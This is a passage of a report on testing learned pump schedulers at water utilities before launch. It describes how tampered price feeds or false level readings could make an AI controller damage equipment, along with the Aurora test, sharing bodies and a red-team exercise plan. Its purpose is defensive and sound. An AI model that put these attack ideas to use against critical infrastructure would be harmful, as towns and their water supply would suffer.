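| Researchers publish a new attack on this kind of policy | The scheduler may only advise until the red team has tried it |

A limit of 20 centimetres is loose enough to avoid constant false alarms. If the flow meters have a combined error of up to 6 cubic metres in an hour, the calculated change in level could be wrong by 3 centimetres. An attacker could stay below the limit by shifting the reading 2 centimetres an hour, which adds up to almost half a metre in a day. Someone should therefore read a gauge at the tank every day and compare it with the level on the screen.

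An attacker may also trigger the fallback repeatedly on purpose. This does little harm if the town can run on the level rule for weeks with only a higher electricity bill. The greater danger is that staff may tire of the interruptions and switch off the check, so the scheduler should regain control only after a named engineer has found the cause and signed off on its return.

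## How engineers and AI researchers can work together before a failure

An assurance case can only cover attacks that somebody has thought of, and the people most likely to think of them rarely meet. Plant engineers know which events break equipment, what protections exist and who could realistically reach a sensor. AI researchers know how trained models fail. The supplier has the model, and government agencies know which groups are attacking utilities and how they get in.

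### A burst main that nobody would predict alone

Suppose a town's learned scheduler decides every 15 minutes whether to run a pump, using electricity prices as one of its inputs. The pump fills a hilltop tank through an old iron main, and each start sends a pressure surge along the pipe. The previous rule, based on the tank's water level, started the pump two or three times a day, so nobody wrote down how many starts the main could withstand.

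An AI researcher who tests a copy of the policy finds that tiny changes in the price feed make it switch the pump on and off at alternate steps, or 48 starts a day. This looks harmless to the researcher because the tank level moves up and down by only about 12 centimetres, assuming it rises by half a metre an hour with the pump on and falls as fast with it off.

The supplier knows that several contractors share a login to the price feed, but isn't worried, because the prices are public. A government analyst knows that a criminal group has been stealing contractors' logins, but has no reason to connect this with water mains. The engineers would recognise the danger at once if they saw the pump behave this way, but they never have.

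Together, these facts mean that someone with a stolen login might burst the main without sending the pump any commands. A simple fix would be a timer in the PLC that keeps the pump on or off for at least two hours at a time, unless the tank reaches a level limit. This would limit the pump to about six starts a day, and the engineers would have to judge whether the main can withstand that many.

### The Aurora generator test

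Idaho National Laboratory showed the value of combining such knowledge in March 2007, when it staged an attack on a diesel generator in a test named Aurora. A generator connected to an alternating-current grid has to turn in step with it. Francis's 2011 presentation, *NERC Aurora Alert Update*, notes that utilities had known for years that reconnecting a machine out of step could do damage. Aurora showed that an attacker could cause this damage deliberately. According to EPRI, the testers repeatedly opened the breaker between a generator and the grid and closed it when the two were out of step, until the mechanical stress damaged the generator. No publicly known attack had used the method.

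The response took much longer than the test. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had told a few utility leaders about the hazard in February 2007. Security Management's *Slow Going in Utility Cybersecurity* (2009) reports that in March DHS told a committee of NERC, the grid reliability body, but forbade the members to discuss it with other companies. Power companies received a restricted advisory in June. NERC had no system for alerting them, and compiled a contact list of about 1,800 organisations only afterwards.

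NERC's Aurora specialist, Tim Roxey, later told the trade press that the first advisory caused a lot of confusion because its writers lacked some of the engineering details. SC Magazine's *NERC requiring power companies to mitigate Aurora flaw* reports that NERC followed it with fuller guidance in October 2010, more than three years after the test. About 1,900 organisations had to report their progress every six months.

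But they did not have to fix anything. By about 2013 only two utilities were fitting protective hardware, according to Power Magazine's *What You Need to Know (and Don’t) About the AURORA Vulnerability*. People who worked for those two utilities or supported their programme wrote the article, so they had an interest in persuading others to follow. They priced a device at less than a few thousand dollars and estimated that a small utility with 20 substations would need 10 to 80 of them. At $3,000 each, the devices would cost $30,000 to $240,000 before installation.

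DHS defended the delay by saying that sharing the information quickly might have created a threat where none existed. But someone leaked the video of the smoking generator to the press later in 2007, so attackers could learn of the hazard years before most defenders had full guidance on preventing it.

Idaho National Laboratory later developed Cyber-Informed Engineering, which brings this kind of thinking into plant design, and the Department of Energy published a national strategy for it in 2022. Engineers list the consequences they cannot accept, then look for design changes that prevent them even if an attacker controls the software. For the old main, the PLC timer only partly meets this aim, because an intruder could reprogram the PLC. A surge tank would protect the pipe by absorbing the pressure, whatever the software did. Engineers can use the method without understanding the learned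 policy, but it only covers the consequences they have listed.

### Where a utility could report the weakness

Utilities and the government exchange warnings and reports through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). NERC runs the one for electricity, and WaterISAC serves water utilities. The electricity centre also organises GridEx, a large exercise every two years in which utilities practise responding to attacks. The exercise is good evidence that companies use the centre, but practising a response is different from searching a new controller for weaknesses before launch.

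CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two discussion exercises on AI security incidents, with participants from industry, the federal government and other countries. CISA used the lessons in its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, published in January 2025. The playbook explains what organisations can voluntarily tell CISA about attacks on AI systems and how CISA handles the information. The exercises took place before the playbook was published, so they can't show how well it works in a real incident.

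The White House also ordered an ISAC for AI security in 2025. In February 2026, CISA official Nick Andersen said that talks were continuing and that he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). A separate organisation, announced in *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025), already calls itself AI-ISAC, so a utility should check which body it is writing to.

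Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse set up under an executive order of 2 June 2026, is already running. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, it helps CISA and the Treasury check and sort reports of vulnerabilities found with AI. It is less clear whether it would suit a weakness in an AI model. The shared login is an ordinary security flaw, but the scheduler's response to flickering prices is harder to classify because the code works as intended while the trained policy makes a bad choice.

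A federal rule likely to take effect in early 2027 will require many operators in critical sectors to report substantial incidents within 72 hours, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). The rule exempts small businesses, with some exceptions. It would not require anyone to report a weakness that testers find before launch, because such a weakness is not an incident.

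A power company could have a model tested at one of the Department of Energy's testbeds, but the testers would need someone to tell them about the plant's unwritten limits.

### A joint exercise before the launch

The town could instead bring the right people together before it lets the scheduler act. CISA lists senior leaders, specialists in OT, IT and AI, the cybersecurity team and AI vendors among those who should govern AI in a plant. For this exercise, the town needs about seven people:

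- a manager who can refuse the launch, and whose budget does not depend on the savings
- the engineer who maintains the pumps and their protection
- an operator from the night shift
- whoever looks after the network
- a supplier's engineer with authority to hand over a copy of the policy and warn other customers
- an AI tester who does not work for the supplier
- an analyst from WaterISAC or a state agency, who knows how recent intruders got in

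Work starts a few weeks earlier. The engineer writes down everything that could damage the plant, including limits that the old controller never approached. Meanwhile, the tester looks for the inputs that most affect the policy. A measure proposed by Tjhay and colleagues for grid controllers is useful here. For each input, it gives

share = decisions changed while the input was altered ÷ times the input was altered

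A tester might alter one price 400 times and find that the controller's decision changes 120 times, or 30 per cent of the time. The same number of changes to the tank level might alter 20 decisions, or 5 per cent. The network specialist then marks which inputs an outsider could reach. A price feed behind a shared login deserves attention before a level sensor wired directly to the PLC, unless the few decisions the sensor changes are much more harmful.

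Tjhay and colleagues also divide the total reward by the number of times the controller acts, to reveal wasteful actions. Suppose the scheduler earns a reward of 96 on a normal day and switches the pump four times, counting starts and stops, or 24 per switch. Under the flickering prices it earns 95 but switches the pump 96 times, or about 1 per switch. The total reward falls by only 1 per cent, while the reward per switch falls by 96 per cent. With this measure, the researcher would have noticed the odd behaviour, but not the danger to the main.

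On the day, the team connects a copy of the scheduler to a spare PLC and a simulated tank. The tank matches the one in the assurance case, with a floor area of 200 square metres and a permitted level of 2.0 to 3.4 metres. The team agrees on the stopping conditions before it runs anything.

| Scenario | What the team does | What stops the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Flickering prices | Alternates the prices slightly at every step | More than six pump starts in a simulated day |
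| Low forecast | Cuts the demand forecast by 20 per cent before the morning peak | The level falls below 2.0 metres |
| False level | Makes the scheduler and the operator's screen show half a metre too much water | The operator does not notice before the true level reaches 2.0 metres |
| Break-in at the supplier | Has the supplier phone at 2 a.m. on a Sunday to report a stolen password | Staff cannot disconnect the scheduler and restore the level rule within three hours |

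The low forecast tests whether the PLC corrects a bad plan. The permitted range holds 280 cubic metres, so at a true demand of 100 cubic metres an hour, a full tank can supply the town from that range for 2.8 hours without pumping. With a forecast of 80, the scheduler might plan to leave the pump off for 3.5 hours to avoid expensive electricity. The town would use 350 cubic metres in that time, and the level would fall to 1.65 metres unless the PLC started the pump at 2.0 metres.

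The manager should also refuse the launch if the supplier won't provide a copy of the policy, or if nobody knows who can change an important input. A delay would cost the town little. If it spends $100,000 a year on electricity for pumping and the scheduler would save 5 per cent of that, waiting three months costs about $1,250.

One scenario should stay secret until the day of the exercise, because staff who know what is coming will watch for it. Even then, a pass covers only the handful of attacks tested. The main benefit of the exercise may be the engineer's list of hazards, which the town can reuse with its next supplier.

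### Who receives the findings

Aurora suggests that the participants should agree on how to share the results before the exercise. The town and the supplier need the full results the same day. CISA advises AI vendors to disclose any sign that their products can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. This advice is voluntary, so the town should write disclosure into the contract and require the supplier to inform its other customers too.

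Other customers can protect themselves before the supplier has retrained the policy. An engineer can act on the advice "Limit pump starts in the PLC", which does not reveal which input an attacker would need to falsify. A clever attacker might work that out from the advice, but would still need access to the system. WaterISAC could send its members the same warning without naming the town.

Researchers also need to publish, because other suppliers may be making the same mistake. Forescout set a reasonable example by waiting for manufacturers to fix their solar inverters before publishing its findings. A learned policy may take longer to fix, because engineers have to retest it after retraining. If the supplier stops making progress, the researcher can demonstrate the weakness on a public simulated network such as C-Town and publish the results without naming the product. Waiting for every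 customer to update would let one slow utility delay the warning to everyone else.

### Secret data and the fear of lawsuits

Utilities have good reasons to keep plant data from outside researchers. CISA warns that network diagrams and control logic stay useful to attackers for a long time, and that a trained model may retain information about the measurements used to train it. A stolen copy of the policy could therefore reveal information about the plant as well as help an attacker design false data.

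The researcher can work on the utility's computer and take away only the results. A first search does not need the inputs' real names. The researcher can establish that input 47 changes three in ten decisions without knowing what it measures, and the engineer can look it up afterwards. The researcher needs to know more to judge whether a false reading would look plausible, so that part of the work belongs on site.

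Liability is harder to deal with. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 legally protects companies that share information about threats and defences, but it expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House has passed a defence bill that would extend the law through 2035, and that 35 business associations, some representing energy companies and water utilities, want Congress to keep the extension. The Senate has not begun debating its own bill. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

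New arrangements have not filled the gap. ANCHOR-CI, DHS's new council for working with infrastructure companies, lacks the liability protections its predecessor offered, as Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* points out. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* raises liability and confidentiality as considerations for companies thinking of joining Gold Eagle.

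On 12 November 2026, the White House's AI task force discussed how to let infrastructure companies report vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. CISA, which has the most experience working with those companies on AI, has no visible role in the task force. Experts told Geller (2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*) that the group could struggle without CISA.

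A town can settle some of this by contract. The participants can agree in advance on who may see the findings, and that no confidentiality clause will prevent them from warning other utilities. But a contract won't stop a flooded homeowner from suing. Because a written finding could be damaging evidence if the town launched the scheduler anyway, managers may decide it is safer not to look for problems.

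Regulators can discourage utilities from fixing weaknesses. Power Magazine argues that NERC's approach to the Aurora vulnerability may have discouraged utilities from fitting protective devices, because doing so could bring more of their substations under its security rules and audits. A regulator that wants utilities to test learned controllers should therefore avoid penalising them for weaknesses they find, report and fix before launch. Legal protection shouldn't cover a utility that launches a controller with a known, serious weakness.

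### Small utilities and the case for passwords first

Many waterworks could not assemble seven people for such an exercise. After the August 2026 warning about Siemens PLCs, John Watters, chief executive of the security company iCounter, described to SC Media the kind of utility where one IT person looks after everything from email to the treatment plant's PLCs. His example had 900 employees, which would make it unusually large, but smaller utilities are unlikely to have more security staff. Watters wants direct funding, shared tools for detecting attacks and regional coordination instead of more advisories. His company sells security services, but utilities could share specialists without buying from it.

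Some shared help is starting to appear. The Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a pilot with OpenAI in September to explore how AI could help state and local governments and infrastructure organisations defend themselves. The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, an industry body that exchanges information with the ISACs, has nearly 50 leading companies in sectors including energy and water and hopes to add small ones, according to Business News This Week's *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs*. Neither announcement mentions testing learned controllers. CISA's capacity to help is also uncertain, as Cybersecurity Dive described the agency as working to fill its depleted workforce.

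With so little help available, a town's manager might reasonably ask why anyone should spend money on the problem of flickering prices when the PLC still has its factory password. An intruder who gets into the PLC doesn't need to fool the scheduler. Changing passwords and taking PLCs off the internet also protects every town, including the many, presumably most, that have no learned controller.

That argument is right about the order of spending, but it also counts against installing the scheduler. A town can run its pumps without a learned policy, so if it can't afford both the basic protections and the tests, it should keep the level rule. A town that installs the scheduler still needs the tests even with the basic protections in place. Network separation has to let through the price feed that the scheduler depends on, and false prices can arrive by the same route.

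The cost of testing a policy depends heavily on how many towns share it. If a thorough test costs $50,000, one town saving $5,000 a year would spend ten years of savings on it. If 100 towns buy the same policy and split the bill, each pays $500, or about five weeks' savings. A state agency or a group of utilities could commission the test and make the supplier pay for it as a condition of sale. Each town would still need an engineer to check the results against its own pumps and pipes, since a test of the shared policy can't account for local conditions such as an old iron main.
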